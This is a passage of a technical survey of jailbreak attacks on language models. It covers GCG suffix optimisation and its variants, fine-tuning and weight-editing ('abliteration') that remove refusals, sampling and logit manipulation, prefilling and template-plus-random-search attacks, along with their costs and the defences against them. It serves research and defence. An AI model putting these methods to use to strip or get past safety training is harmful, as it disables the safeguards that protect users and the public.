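GCG's settings also need tuning, especially against a hardened model. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) uses the toy task of stopping a model from writing the word "purple". Once the model had been through defensive training, GCG needed longer suffixes, more steps and sometimes a handwritten starting suffix. A run took 12 hours on average on an A100, an older Nvidia chip.

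The attacker also has to reproduce the format of the conversation during the search, since the loss depends on every token in the input. Software wraps a user's message in role markers and usually adds the developer's standing instructions, and with a hosted model the attacker has to guess some of this. The search works on tokens, but the attacker sends text, which the target's software may split into different tokens. Hofer and colleagues discard any candidate whose tokens change when converted to text and back.

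People could also edit prompts by hand after the search. When suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of Zou's co-authors reworded the readable part of each prompt, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and got the model to answer nearly all of the remaining requests.

### Unreadable suffixes and perplexity filters

GCG's loss contains no reward for sense, so its suffixes are mostly jumbled words and punctuation. Zou and colleagues did notice scraps of meaningful instruction in some of them. The jumble gives defenders something to measure. The perplexity of a text with $N$ tokens is

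$$\mathrm{PPL}(x_{1:N}) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})\right),$$

which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing between at each point. Ordinary prose scores low and a GCG suffix scores high, so a filter can reject any message above a threshold. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) was an early study of such filters. They are very cheap compared with the attack, as one forward pass through a small model can undo the result of 256,000. But the threshold has to leave room for legitimate messages that also look improbable, such as computer code, tables and lists of names.

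Attack researchers responded by making readability part of the objective. AutoDAN, which Sicheng Zhu and colleagues introduced in October 2023, writes its text from left to right instead of editing a fixed block. For each new token, it uses the gradient to shortlist options, then weighs how much each one raises the probability of the target opening against how naturally it continues the text. The output reads much more like ordinary prose, so perplexity alone no longer identifies it. (A different attack from the same year, also called AutoDAN, evolves whole prompts with a genetic algorithm.) The drawback is that requiring readability rules out most of the strings GCG can use.

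### Making the search more efficient

*Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 30 methods derived from GCG and used AI agents to find better ones. The human-designed versions mostly change either how the program picks candidates, how it measures them, or what loss it minimises.

MAC adds momentum, a standard technique in which each step also uses the gradients of earlier steps, so the search changes direction less erratically. Probe sampling uses a much smaller model to screen the candidates, so the target model has to evaluate only some of them. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that both methods succeeded on 56% of requests to Llama 2, compared with 54% for plain GCG. A similar success rate is expected for probe sampling, which is meant to achieve the same result as GCG with less computing.

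I-GCG varies the target opening, changes several tokens in one step, and starts from a suffix that has already worked on an easy request. In the same comparison, it succeeded on every request. Much of this success seems to come from the starting suffix, because when Xu, Li and colleagues gave every request the same fixed initial suffix instead, I-GCG's success rate fell to 68%, after 604 iterations on average. Finding the starting suffix is a fixed cost in the sense used earlier. With the settings in the comparison, the attacker runs 1,000 iterations once to find it, then at most 500 on each further request.

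Continuous relaxations return to the approach of GBDA and PEZ. During optimisation, each position in the suffix holds a blend of tokens, so one gradient step can adjust the entire suffix without hundreds of trial swaps. The drawback is still that the blends must be converted to real tokens at the end, and a blend that works well may have no good equivalent. GBDA and PEZ both ranked near the bottom when Ben-Tov and Sharif gave all 14 methods the same computing limit.

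TAO-Attack, from March 2026, starts from a weakness in GCG's loss. A model can write the agreeable opening and then refuse anyway, or give an answer with nothing harmful in it. Xu, Li and colleagues therefore collect a few of the model's refusals and penalise them. If $x$ is the request with its suffix, $x_T$ the target opening and $r$ a refusal, the loss is at first

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\log p(x_T\mid x) + \alpha \log p(r\mid x, x_T).$$

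Minimising the second term makes the refusal less likely to follow the opening, and $\alpha$ sets that term's weight. Once the model reliably writes the opening, the program switches to a loss that penalises the unhelpful continuation the model has just produced. It switches back if refusals return.

TAO-Attack also ranks swaps differently from GCG. GCG predicts a swap's improvement by multiplying the size of the gradient, the distance between the old and new embeddings, and the cosine of the angle between the step and the downhill direction. A distant token can therefore score well even if it lies in a poor direction, and the prediction is least reliable over long distances. TAO-Attack first keeps the tokens with the best direction, then considers distance.

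Xu, Li and colleagues tested the parts separately. The new ranking raised success from 55% to 65% and cut the average number of iterations from 702 to 620. Adding the refusal penalty and dropping the I-GCG style of opening raised success to 100% with 261 iterations. The second-stage loss reduced the iterations to 243. Most of the gain thus came from changing what the search optimized for, and relatively little from improving the search method. This is in some tension with Ben-Tov and Sharif's finding that new losses brought no consistent gain, although they tested different losses.

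*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces one run of 500 steps with ten runs of 30 steps, then continues the best four for 50 steps each, which keeps the total at 500. The paper reports that success on Llama 2 rose from 43.7% to 78.7%, while search time fell from 471 minutes to 195. It attributes the time saved to spreading the search effort differently, but that doesn't explain why the same number of steps took less than half the time. The standard deviations in one of the paper's tables are also labelled as placeholders, so these figures deserve some caution.

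Papers that introduce a new method tend to report large improvements over GCG, each under its own conditions. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared methods using equal amounts of computing and found more modest improvements. GCG's average rank across four models was about 4.5 out of 14. PAL, a variant that samples candidates slightly differently, had the best average rank, about 3, followed by MAC at about 3.5. Only PAL's lead over GCG was statistically significant.

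### The dispute over transfer

If suffixes transfer dependably, an attacker who has an open model doesn't need the target's weights. The 2023 results suggested that they do, but Zou and colleagues cautioned that Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations. This made it in part a copy of GPT-3.5, the model on which the suffixes worked best. Zou and colleagues also found that long runs could overfit, so that success on the hosted models declined while the loss on the open models kept falling.

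In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the procedure with the same groups of source models and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They measured the gain over the success rate without a suffix, averaged over three suffixes per group. Transfer was inconsistent: some suffixes worked on Guanaco 7B and on MPT 7B, another open chatbot, but the average gain was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one of the two Starling models. Those three had been trained on human or AI preferences, while Vicuna and Guanaco had been trained mainly to imitate sample answers. Suffixes also did not transfer between the two sizes of Llama 2.

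The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little to GPT-4. They argue that most runs fail to find a transferable suffix, not that none exist. Zou and colleagues reported results for the best of several suffixes or counted a success if any of them worked. That shows what an attacker can achieve with a few tries, while an average shows what to expect from a single run.

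The studies also measured success differently. Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, and consider that the older practice of searching for refusal phrases is brittle. The list of phrases in *Baseline Defenses*, which follows the practice of Zou and colleagues, includes the word "illegal", so a full answer containing that word counts as a refusal. Nonsense also counts as a success if it contains none of the listed phrases.

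Suffixes made for one request vary widely in how often they work on others. For *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) generated over 1,000 suffixes for Gemma 2, each for a single request, and tested them on other requests. Most worked on more than 2% of those requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%. An attacker can generate many suffixes and keep the best, but each one requires another search.

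Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for what the successful ones have in common, using 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models. They relied on an earlier finding that a model's internal activations contain a "refusal direction". To find it, they subtract the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. If $v$ is this direction, $a$ the activations for a request and $a_s$ those for the request with a suffix, the "push" of the suffix is

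$$\langle a, v\rangle - \langle a_s, v\rangle.$$

Suffixes that pushed a model's activations further from the refusal direction were more likely to transfer, and requests that activated that direction only weakly were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two requests did little to predict whether a suffix would transfer between them. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the harder of the two models to break, transferred better to Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did to Llama. This helps an attacker choose a source model, but measuring the push on a hosted model requires its weights.

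Attacks transferred to newer commercial models mostly fail. Xu, Li and colleagues developed suffixes on Vicuna 7B and tested them on other models. The TAO-Attack suffix succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on only 8% with GPT-4 Turbo, 6% with Gemini 1.5 and 4% with Gemini 2. The plain GCG suffix succeeded on 30%, 0%, 4% and 0% of requests to the same models, in that order. Hofer and colleagues tested injections that had worked on Qwen3 4B against larger models. The success rate was about 22% to 36% within the Qwen family, but below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their test is stricter than a jailbreak test because the agent must carry out a specific action with the right details, so the low figures may partly reflect the difficulty of the task.

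The main recent counterevidence comes from Xiao and colleagues, who report a 44.8% success rate for plain GCG on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, using suffixes generated on Llama 2. But their prompts also tell the model in plain words how to begin its answer. Xiao and colleagues don't report results for that instruction without the suffix, so it may account for much of the success.

Part of the problem may be that combining gradients from several source models usually requires them to split text into the same tokens, which limits an attacker to closely related models. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) avoids gradients partly to escape this restriction. Transfer may also be easier when the target is derived from a model the attacker already has. *One Leak Away* (2025) studies this case, in which a company fine-tunes a known pretrained model and keeps the result private. The attack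 examines the pretrained model's internals for signs that a suffix will still work after fine-tuning, and directs the search towards suffixes that show them. The attacker needs the pretrained model's weights but not the target's.

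## Retraining the target model, from autumn 2023

An attacker who can compute gradients can use them to change the model instead of the prompt. Fine-tuning keeps the text fixed and adjusts the weights, the reverse of what GCG does. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the attack as an ordinary fine-tuning problem. Each of $m$ training examples has standing instructions $s_i$, a request $u_i$ and a desired answer $a_i$. Training looks for the change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights $\theta$ that minimises

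$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\, \theta + \Delta\theta).$$

Retraining a model to remove its refusals minimises the same training loss as ordinary fine-tuning, such as a company training a chatbot on customer service records. Only the choice of examples differs. The retrained model also complies with harmful requests that were not among the examples.

Once the model has stopped refusing, the attacker can make requests in plain language. In the cost per request, $F/n + c$, $F$ is now the cost of preparing the data and retraining, and $c$ is the cost of an ordinary query. The developer can't patch a retrained model on the attacker's own hardware, so the number of requests, $n$, can grow without limit. The highest estimate of $F$ in the early studies is about $245, which adds $2.45 per request over 100 requests and about 2.5 cents over 10,000.

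### Four studies in October and November 2023

Qi and colleagues wrote 330 forbidden requests based on the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised the success rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than $0.20 in fees to OpenAI. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, with 7 billion parameters, the rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.0% with 100. The ten-example run updated Llama 2's weights only five times, whereas Meta had used far more data and many rounds of training to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues concluded that such training changes a model only superficially.

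In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) retrained eight open models from five organisations, using 100 examples and about one hour of GPU time for each. They tested the models on 200 questions from three categories left out of the training data. The original models answered 0% to 25.5% of the questions, and the retrained models answered 98% to 99.5%. With 50 training examples, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 still answered 93%. The training data consisted of single exchanges in English, but the same Llama model also answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French.

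Both of these studies retrained all the weights of their open models, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard way to reduce the cost. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product corrects it:

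$$h = Wx + BAx.$$

If $W$ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. If $A$ has 8 rows and $B$ has 8 columns, they contain 131,072 numbers in total, so there are 512 times fewer to train. Lermen and colleagues also stored the frozen weights at lower precision, which let them retrain the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on one GPU. They spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data.

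The original model refused 744 of 783 test requests, and the retrained model refused 5, or 0.6%. Adding 103 requests about copyrighted material, a category absent from the training data, raised its refusal rate to 1.9%. A person read all 886 responses to catch refusals that the automatic phrase search had missed.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to attack GPT-4, then the strongest commercial model. With 340 training examples, the attack succeeded on 56 of 59 test prompts (94.9%), up from 4 (6.8%) before fine-tuning. The study counted an answer as a success even if it also tried to dissuade the user from the act. Qi and colleagues' top score may exclude such answers, and Lermen and colleagues counted refusals without grading the answers. The percentages from these studies are therefore not directly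 comparable, but all the studies found that refusals largely disappeared.

The training runs without human involvement, so most of the labour goes into preparing the examples, and models did much of that work. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 11,692 different questions and an older, less restrictive model answer them. Software then picked a varied subset, and people checked the final 100 pairs and corrected some grammar. Qi and colleagues took their harmful examples from an existing public dataset and verified them by hand. Zhan and colleagues used 78 prompts that student assistants wrote in about an hour and 520 more from the AdvBench set. An open model that does not refuse requests wrote the answers, and one researcher then removed the harmless ones by hand.

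Zhan and colleagues also estimated that repeating their work with commercial services would cost $135 for writing the prompts, about $45 for generating and filtering the answers, and about $63 for fine-tuning GPT-4. OpenAI did not yet sell GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public, so they guessed its price from the ratio between OpenAI's ordinary charges for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Human writing therefore made up more than half of $F$, and an attacker can avoid that cost by having a model write the prompts, as Yang and colleagues did.

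The retrained models lost little of their general ability. In Yang and colleagues' study, retraining changed each model's average score on six standard tests by between −1.0 and +2.6 points. GPT-4's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 82.0% to 81.3%, even though a weaker model had written the answers it was retrained on.

However, asking plainly did not always work. Zhan and colleagues tried 16 more complex requests, some of them on topics where the weaker model knew little. The retrained GPT-4 answered 10 straight away and the other 6 only after a longer conversation. The original GPT-4 still refused when given the longer conversation. Each request far from the training data may therefore take several queries and some human effort.

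### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers with no harmful purpose. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised its rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%, and training it on Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama 2's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally made the loss of safety worse, but more passes through the data did not necessarily do so.

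They suggested that the model may forget its earlier safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with its training to be harmless. The second explanation is close to the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described, except that here the conflict arises during training.

Later evidence suggests that fine-tuned models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data, most of them with 8 to 32 billion parameters. It fits a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to the original model and applies it unchanged after fine-tuning. At the end of the request, the probe still scored a harmful request above a harmless one at least 99.8% of the time,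 even in models that now complied with most harmful requests. Fine-tuning changed the activations more at the last token before the answer begins, and the change was larger where refusal had weakened more. Fine-tuning thus seems to weaken the connection between detecting a harmful request and refusing it, which may partly explain why so few examples are enough.

### Open weights and hosted fine-tuning

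Yi and colleagues classify fine-tuning as a white-box attack, but Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Zhan and colleagues GPT-4, without seeing the weights. They uploaded examples, chose how many times the service would train on them, and received access to the retrained model. Whether attackers have only this kind of access or the weights themselves matters a great deal for defence.

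With open weights, the attacker trains the model on their own or rented hardware, where the developer can't observe or block the training. Lermen and colleagues stress that the developer also can't recall released weights if the model later proves dangerous.

*Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) estimates that removing safety training took hundreds of GPU hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Volkov retrained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 45 minutes for under $2.50, and the 8-billion-parameter version in 5 minutes for under $0.50. Retraining the smaller model on a free online service took 30 minutes. Some of the apparent fall in cost since 2023 is because Volkov reused two existing datasets, of about 5,000 and 18,000 question-and-answer pairs, and left out the cost of making them. Training was only about a quarter of the total cost in the estimate by Zhan and colleagues.

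Only one person has to pay for the retraining. With LoRA and similar methods, the change to the model fits in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which other people can download and add to their own copies, so $F$ is close to zero for them. According to Volkov, a good public version of Llama 3 70B without refusals appeared within 20 days of the model's release.

The provider of a hosted service can screen the uploaded examples, mix in its own safety examples, test the resulting model before the customer can use it, and close the account if the model is misused. If the provider closes the account after $k$ requests, the attacker has spread $F$ over only those requests and must pay it again to continue.

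Early screening was weak, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted all 100 of the openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues used. When they ran the same examples through OpenAI's general moderation tool, it flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave all 100 the highest harmfulness score, so a much better screen was already possible. OpenAI added filters after Zhan and colleagues reported their results, and *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) found that by December 2023 the filter for GPT-4 fine-tuning blocked the harmful datasets in that study. But data with nothing openly harmful in it still passed the screens in both this study and that of Qi and colleagues, and could substantially weaken refusals.

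Harmless training data can also weaken a model's safeguards, even when no one intends it to, so any screen that looks for harmful content can miss such cases. A stricter screen would turn away ordinary customers, and inspecting their data raises concerns about privacy and trade secrets.

Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data reduces harmful answers whether or not the customer intends harm. When Qi and colleagues added 100 examples of refusal to their 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. With the harmless Alpaca dataset, adding 500 safety examples reduced the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%. None of these mixtures restored the model's original level of safety. Testing the finished model catches obvious failures, but Qi and colleagues showed that a model can pass a standard safety test and still answer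 most harmful requests under conditions the test does not cover.

All of these tests of hosted services date from late 2023, so they are weak evidence of how well a current filter would work. They show that the provider's control over the model is more useful than any single filter, because the provider can respond again after the first filter fails.

### Editing the weights directly

By mid-2024, attackers with the weights no longer needed to train the model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), and found that refusal depends on the refusal direction. Transferable suffixes push a single prompt away from this direction, but an edit to the weights can remove it permanently. The edit needs no gradient training, and the computing for a 70-billion-parameter model cost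 less than $5. Volkov's retraining was about as cheap, so the main saving is that nobody has to produce or check harmful sample answers.

The edited 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests on a standard test when its default standing instructions were in place, and to 79.9% when they were left out, which anyone running their own copy can do. For the largest model in each family, the edit changed scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics by between −1.4 and +1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse.

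Practitioners turned the method into free software and named it "abliteration". *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four such tools on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The fastest took about 2 minutes per model, while the slowest took 30 to 110 minutes because it automatically tries different settings, counts the remaining refusals and measures how far the model's behaviour on harmless prompts has shifted. At about $3.30 an hour, the rate implied by Volkov's figures for the 70-billion-parameter model, these runs would cost between 11 cents and $6 each.

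Some of the edits made models much worse at mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changed by between +1.5 and −18.8 points, depending on the tool and the model. The two simpler tools that Young compared reduced accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average across three models, so more automation didn't guarantee a better result, at least with the default settings.

In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (November 2026), Young tested a claim by the developer of a newer editing method that recent models resist the original one. He compared an older and a newer release from each of several model families, giving each of four methods a nominal budget of 100 automated trials and the same cap on how much it could change the model's responses to harmless prompts. An automatic judge counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage refused before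 editing and after the most effective method.

| Older and newer release | Older: before | Older: after | Newer: before | Newer: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8 | 3.9 | 89.9 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | 88.3 | 26.6 | 89.3 | 0.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B | 83.2 | 3.6 | 84.1 | 10.8 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and Mistral Small 3.2 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 73.6 | 4.0 |

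The newer Qwen and Olmo models kept more of their refusals than their predecessors, the newer Gemma kept far fewer, and Mistral hardly changed. The smaller differences may be chance, because repeated searches on two smaller models gave results with a standard deviation of roughly nine points. The budget also limited the outcome. Edited versions that others had already published refused only 1.4% of the prompts for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.7% for Olmo 3.1, and their average scores on ability tests were within one point of the original models' scores.

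Those losses are small compared with the ones Zhu and colleagues measured with jailbreak prompts. The models and tests differ, but an edited model also does not have to decode the request. But an edit cannot add knowledge. Young cites an experiment in which an edit raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47% but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. He tested models only up to about 32 billion parameters, well below the size of the largest open models, which need much more hardware to edit or run.

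### Training models to resist tampering

Even if developers can't prevent people from changing an open model, they can try to make the change expensive. Tamper-resistant training tries to raise $F$ in the cost formula by producing a model that still refuses harmful requests, or becomes useless for harmful purposes, after someone retrains or edits its weights.

In his review of this work, Young describes a method that removes the refusal direction at random during training, so that the model learns to refuse without it. This cut the success of later attacks by about 95%. Another approach trains the model on longer refusals, which spreads the refusal signal over more tokens. Editing the model then reduced refusals by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% in ordinary models. Adversarial training against removal of the direction lowered attack success on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. An imperfect defence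 can still be useful, since some attackers will give up if an attack that took an hour and a few dollars now takes several weeks and thousands of dollars.

But these defences tend to work best against the kind of attack they were designed for. In one of the studies Young reviews, defences built to resist fine-tuning did little against direct editing. An attacker who tried 96 simple edits on Llama 3.1 8B and kept the best one succeeded 79–98% of the time, compared with 99% on the undefended model. Defences that hide or protect the refusal direction are similarly limited, because newer editing methods don't depend on finding it.

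Olmo 3.1's resistance to tampering depended heavily on the method Young used, so testing only one method could make it seem much harder to tamper with than it was. The best edit based on refusal directions left it refusing 41.7% of the harmful prompts, compared with 3.6% for OLMo 2. The newer method, which adjusts the weights to make the model process harmful requests more like harmless ones, reduced Olmo 3.1's refusal rate to 10.8%. Young did not measure what caused the resistance, which may not have come from a deliberate defence.

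Sharing makes the developer's task even harder, because if one well-equipped person gets past the defence and publishes the result, everyone else only has to download it. The defence therefore has to deter the most capable attacker who is willing to publish, not just the average one.

Young describes a recent defence designed on the assumption that attackers will remove a model's refusals. After tampering, the model responds to most hazardous requests with false information. An attacker who only counts refusals would believe that the edit had worked. To use the model safely, they would have to check each new answer, which takes extra work every time and requires expertise they may not have.

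## Attacks that use the model's output probabilities, from autumn 2023

In autumn 2023, researchers began to exploit the output probabilities of models that had not been retrained or edited. Even when a model refuses, the first word of a compliant answer usually has some small probability. An attacker who controls how the software picks tokens can get that word chosen without changing the request. An attacker who can only read the probabilities can use them to score candidate prompts during a search.

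### Changing how the answer is sampled

The simplest method is to vary the sampling settings, as Huang, Gupta and colleagues did in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023). One of these settings is the temperature $\tau$, which divides every logit before the software computes the probabilities:

$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

If a first token that begins a refusal is 1,000 times as likely as one that begins a compliant answer at temperature 1, it is only about 32 times as likely at temperature 2. If these were the only two options, the chance of drawing the compliant token at least once in fifty tries would rise from about 5% to 79%. Two related settings restrict which tokens can be drawn. Top-k limits the draw to the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p limits it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at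 least $p$.

Yi and colleagues report that this attack had a significant success rate across 11 models. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, repeated it on Llama 2. With the best temperature they found, the 70-billion-parameter model answered 80.3% of the AdvBench requests. But GPT-4 gave the answers an average harmfulness score of only 1.75, compared with 1.00 for the untouched model and 4.07 for the strongest attack in the study. Apparently, many of the answers didn't refuse the request but were of little use. The attacker also has to remove the developer's standing instructions. According to Zhao and colleagues, the attack had no success in the original study when those instructions were in place.

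*Make Them Spill the Beans! Coercive Knowledge Extraction from (Production) LLMs* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that forces a compliant opening instead of relying on random sampling to produce one. When the target model refuses, a program deletes its response from the sentence where the refusal begins. The program then has the target model write up to 1,000 replacement sentences, each starting with a different one of the most likely first tokens. A language model trained to judge whether one text supports another picks the replacement that best fits the question, and the target model continues from there. The program repeats the process if the target model refuses again.

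The token that leads to an answer may rank in the hundreds by probability, but the program rarely has to force many such tokens. Zhang and colleagues needed an average of 2.76 interventions per question, for answers of over 200 tokens. Forcing many unlikely tokens would make the text less coherent. In a test with 50 questions and ten models, three of them commercial, the method succeeded 92% of the time with a single run and 98% with five.

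The method requires access to the model's output logits and the ability to restart the model in the middle of an answer, from a token of the attacker's choice. Zhang and colleagues understate this by describing it as needing only the logits. With 1,000 trial sentences per intervention, an average answer requires about 2,760 trial sentences. Someone running their own copy of the model can generate the sentences for each intervention in one batch, while a customer of a hosted service would normally pay for every sentence.

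Some services have offered a more direct form of this control, called prefilling, in which the customer writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it. The attacker can write the agreeable opening directly, whereas GCG needs a long search to make it likely. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) combined prefilling with a hand-written template and reported 100% success on six Claude models, from Claude 2.0 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any search. Claude 2.1 was the most resistant: it took up to 100 tries per request, and some of the answers the judge accepted were false positives.

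An agreeable opening is not always enough. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which forcing Llama 2 to begin with an agreeable word succeeded only 33% of the time. Their own method adjusts the probabilities of every token, using two small models. One is an ordinary safety-trained model, and the other is a copy of it that the attacker has retrained to stop refusing. If the large target gives token $t$ the probability $p_L(t)$, and the small original and retrained models give it $p_S(t)$ and $p_U(t)$, the software samples from

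$$\tilde p(t) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_L(t)\left(\frac{p_U(t)}{p_S(t)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the large model gives a refusing token a probability of 0.98 and a compliant one 0.01. The small original gives them 0.95 and 0.01, and its retrained copy 0.01 and 0.90. With $\alpha = 1$, the refusing token's weight falls to about 0.01 and the compliant token's rises to 0.90, so the software now picks the compliant token about 99% of the time.

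The small models mainly affect the beginning of the answer. Zhao and colleagues compared safety-trained and retrained versions of Llama 2 token by token and found that their predictions differed most at the start and became more alike as the answer went on. The ratio $p_U/p_S$ therefore moves towards 1, and the large model writes most of the text with little interference. This also helps explain why Zhang and colleagues needed so few interventions.

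With $\alpha = 1.5$, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 99.2% of the AdvBench requests, up from 0.2%. GPT-4 rated its answers as more harmful than those the retrained 7-billion-parameter model gave on its own (4.07 against 3.47). The success rate was only 35.7% when the attacker skipped the retraining and used a small model that had never had safety training. A pair of models with only 1.3 billion parameters each reached 74.0%.

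The attacker retrains a small model instead of a large one, but each query then takes more computing. Running two 7-billion-parameter models alongside a 70-billion-parameter target adds about 20%. At the prices Volkov estimated for Llama 3 in 2024, retraining the smaller model saved only about $2, so the method makes most sense for models too large for the attacker to retrain. The attacker still has to run the large model and alter its probabilities at every token, and all three models must share a vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a closed model that returns some of its logits might also be vulnerable, but they did not test this.

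They also tried a simple defence, training the 13-billion-parameter model for 100 steps to make 200 harmful answers less likely. The defence cut the success rate of the sampling attacks by 20 to 40 percentage points, but cut the success rate of their own attack by only 5 to 10 points.

### Random search guided by one probability

Andriushchenko and colleagues use probabilities to improve the prompt and leave the sampling alone. They put the request in a template, add a suffix of 25 tokens and read one number,

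$$s(x) = \log p(t^\star \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the whole prompt and $t^\star$ is an agreeable first token. In each iteration, the program replaces a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix. It keeps the change if $s$ rises and discards it otherwise. A run lasts up to 10,000 iterations, and the program can start again up to ten times, though one run was usually enough. Chu and colleagues call this attack LAA.

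This search gets much less information from the model than GCG. It computes no gradients, and each iteration scores one candidate by the probability of a single token, while GCG scores 512 candidates over the whole target opening. But it doesn't need the model's weights or the memory to compute gradients, so it can run on a hosted model that reports probabilities. It also needs fewer evaluations, at most 10,000 per run compared with GCG's 256,000.

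Part of the explanation is that GCG gains little from its gradients, as Ben-Tov and Sharif found, and Hofer and colleagues also found. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, tested this with prompt injections. They compared GCG on 50 examples with a version that differed only in choosing its candidates at random. Both used the same starting suffixes and equal numbers of iterations and candidates. Neither was consistently better. The difference between their lowest losses averaged close to zero, and its standard deviation across the examples fell from 8.4 to 2.5 as they averaged over more runs. A single run can therefore make the gradient look useful or harmful by chance.

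White-box access can still make attacks more successful. Pandya and colleagues later used a different loss, based on how much attention the model's internal layers give to the injected instruction, and started GCG from the result. Against a defended version of Llama 3, with 25 adjustable tokens, this raised the success rate from 32.5% to 57.5%. The attack cannot be run through an interface that returns only output probabilities.

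The rest of the explanation is the template, which people wrote. Andriushchenko and colleagues refined it one rule at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo until it worked there without a suffix, and wrote different templates for models that resisted it. The table shows the percentage of 50 AdvBench requests that succeeded. An attack counted as a success only if GPT-4, the judge, gave it full marks.

| Target and template | Template alone | With random search |
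|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, general template | 100 | Not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo, general template | 28 | 96 |
| GPT-4o, template written for it | 72 | 100 |
| Llama 2 7B, general template | 0 | 100 |
| Gemma 7B, general template | 20 | 100 |
| R2D2, general template | 8 | 12 |
| R2D2, template written for it | 90 | 100 |

R2D2, an open model trained to resist GCG, had learned to refuse a request followed by a suffix, and the search made little progress until someone changed the layout of the prompt. On GPT-4o, the general template also scored 0% and the search added little. On Llama 2, however, all the visible improvement came from the search, though it began from a human-written starting point.

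Most of the results in the last column also depend on a technique that Andriushchenko and colleagues call self-transfer. The program first finds a suffix that works for an easy request, then starts its searches for harder requests from that suffix. Without this step, the search on Llama 2 7B succeeded only 50% of the time. I-GCG gains much of its advantage in the same way.

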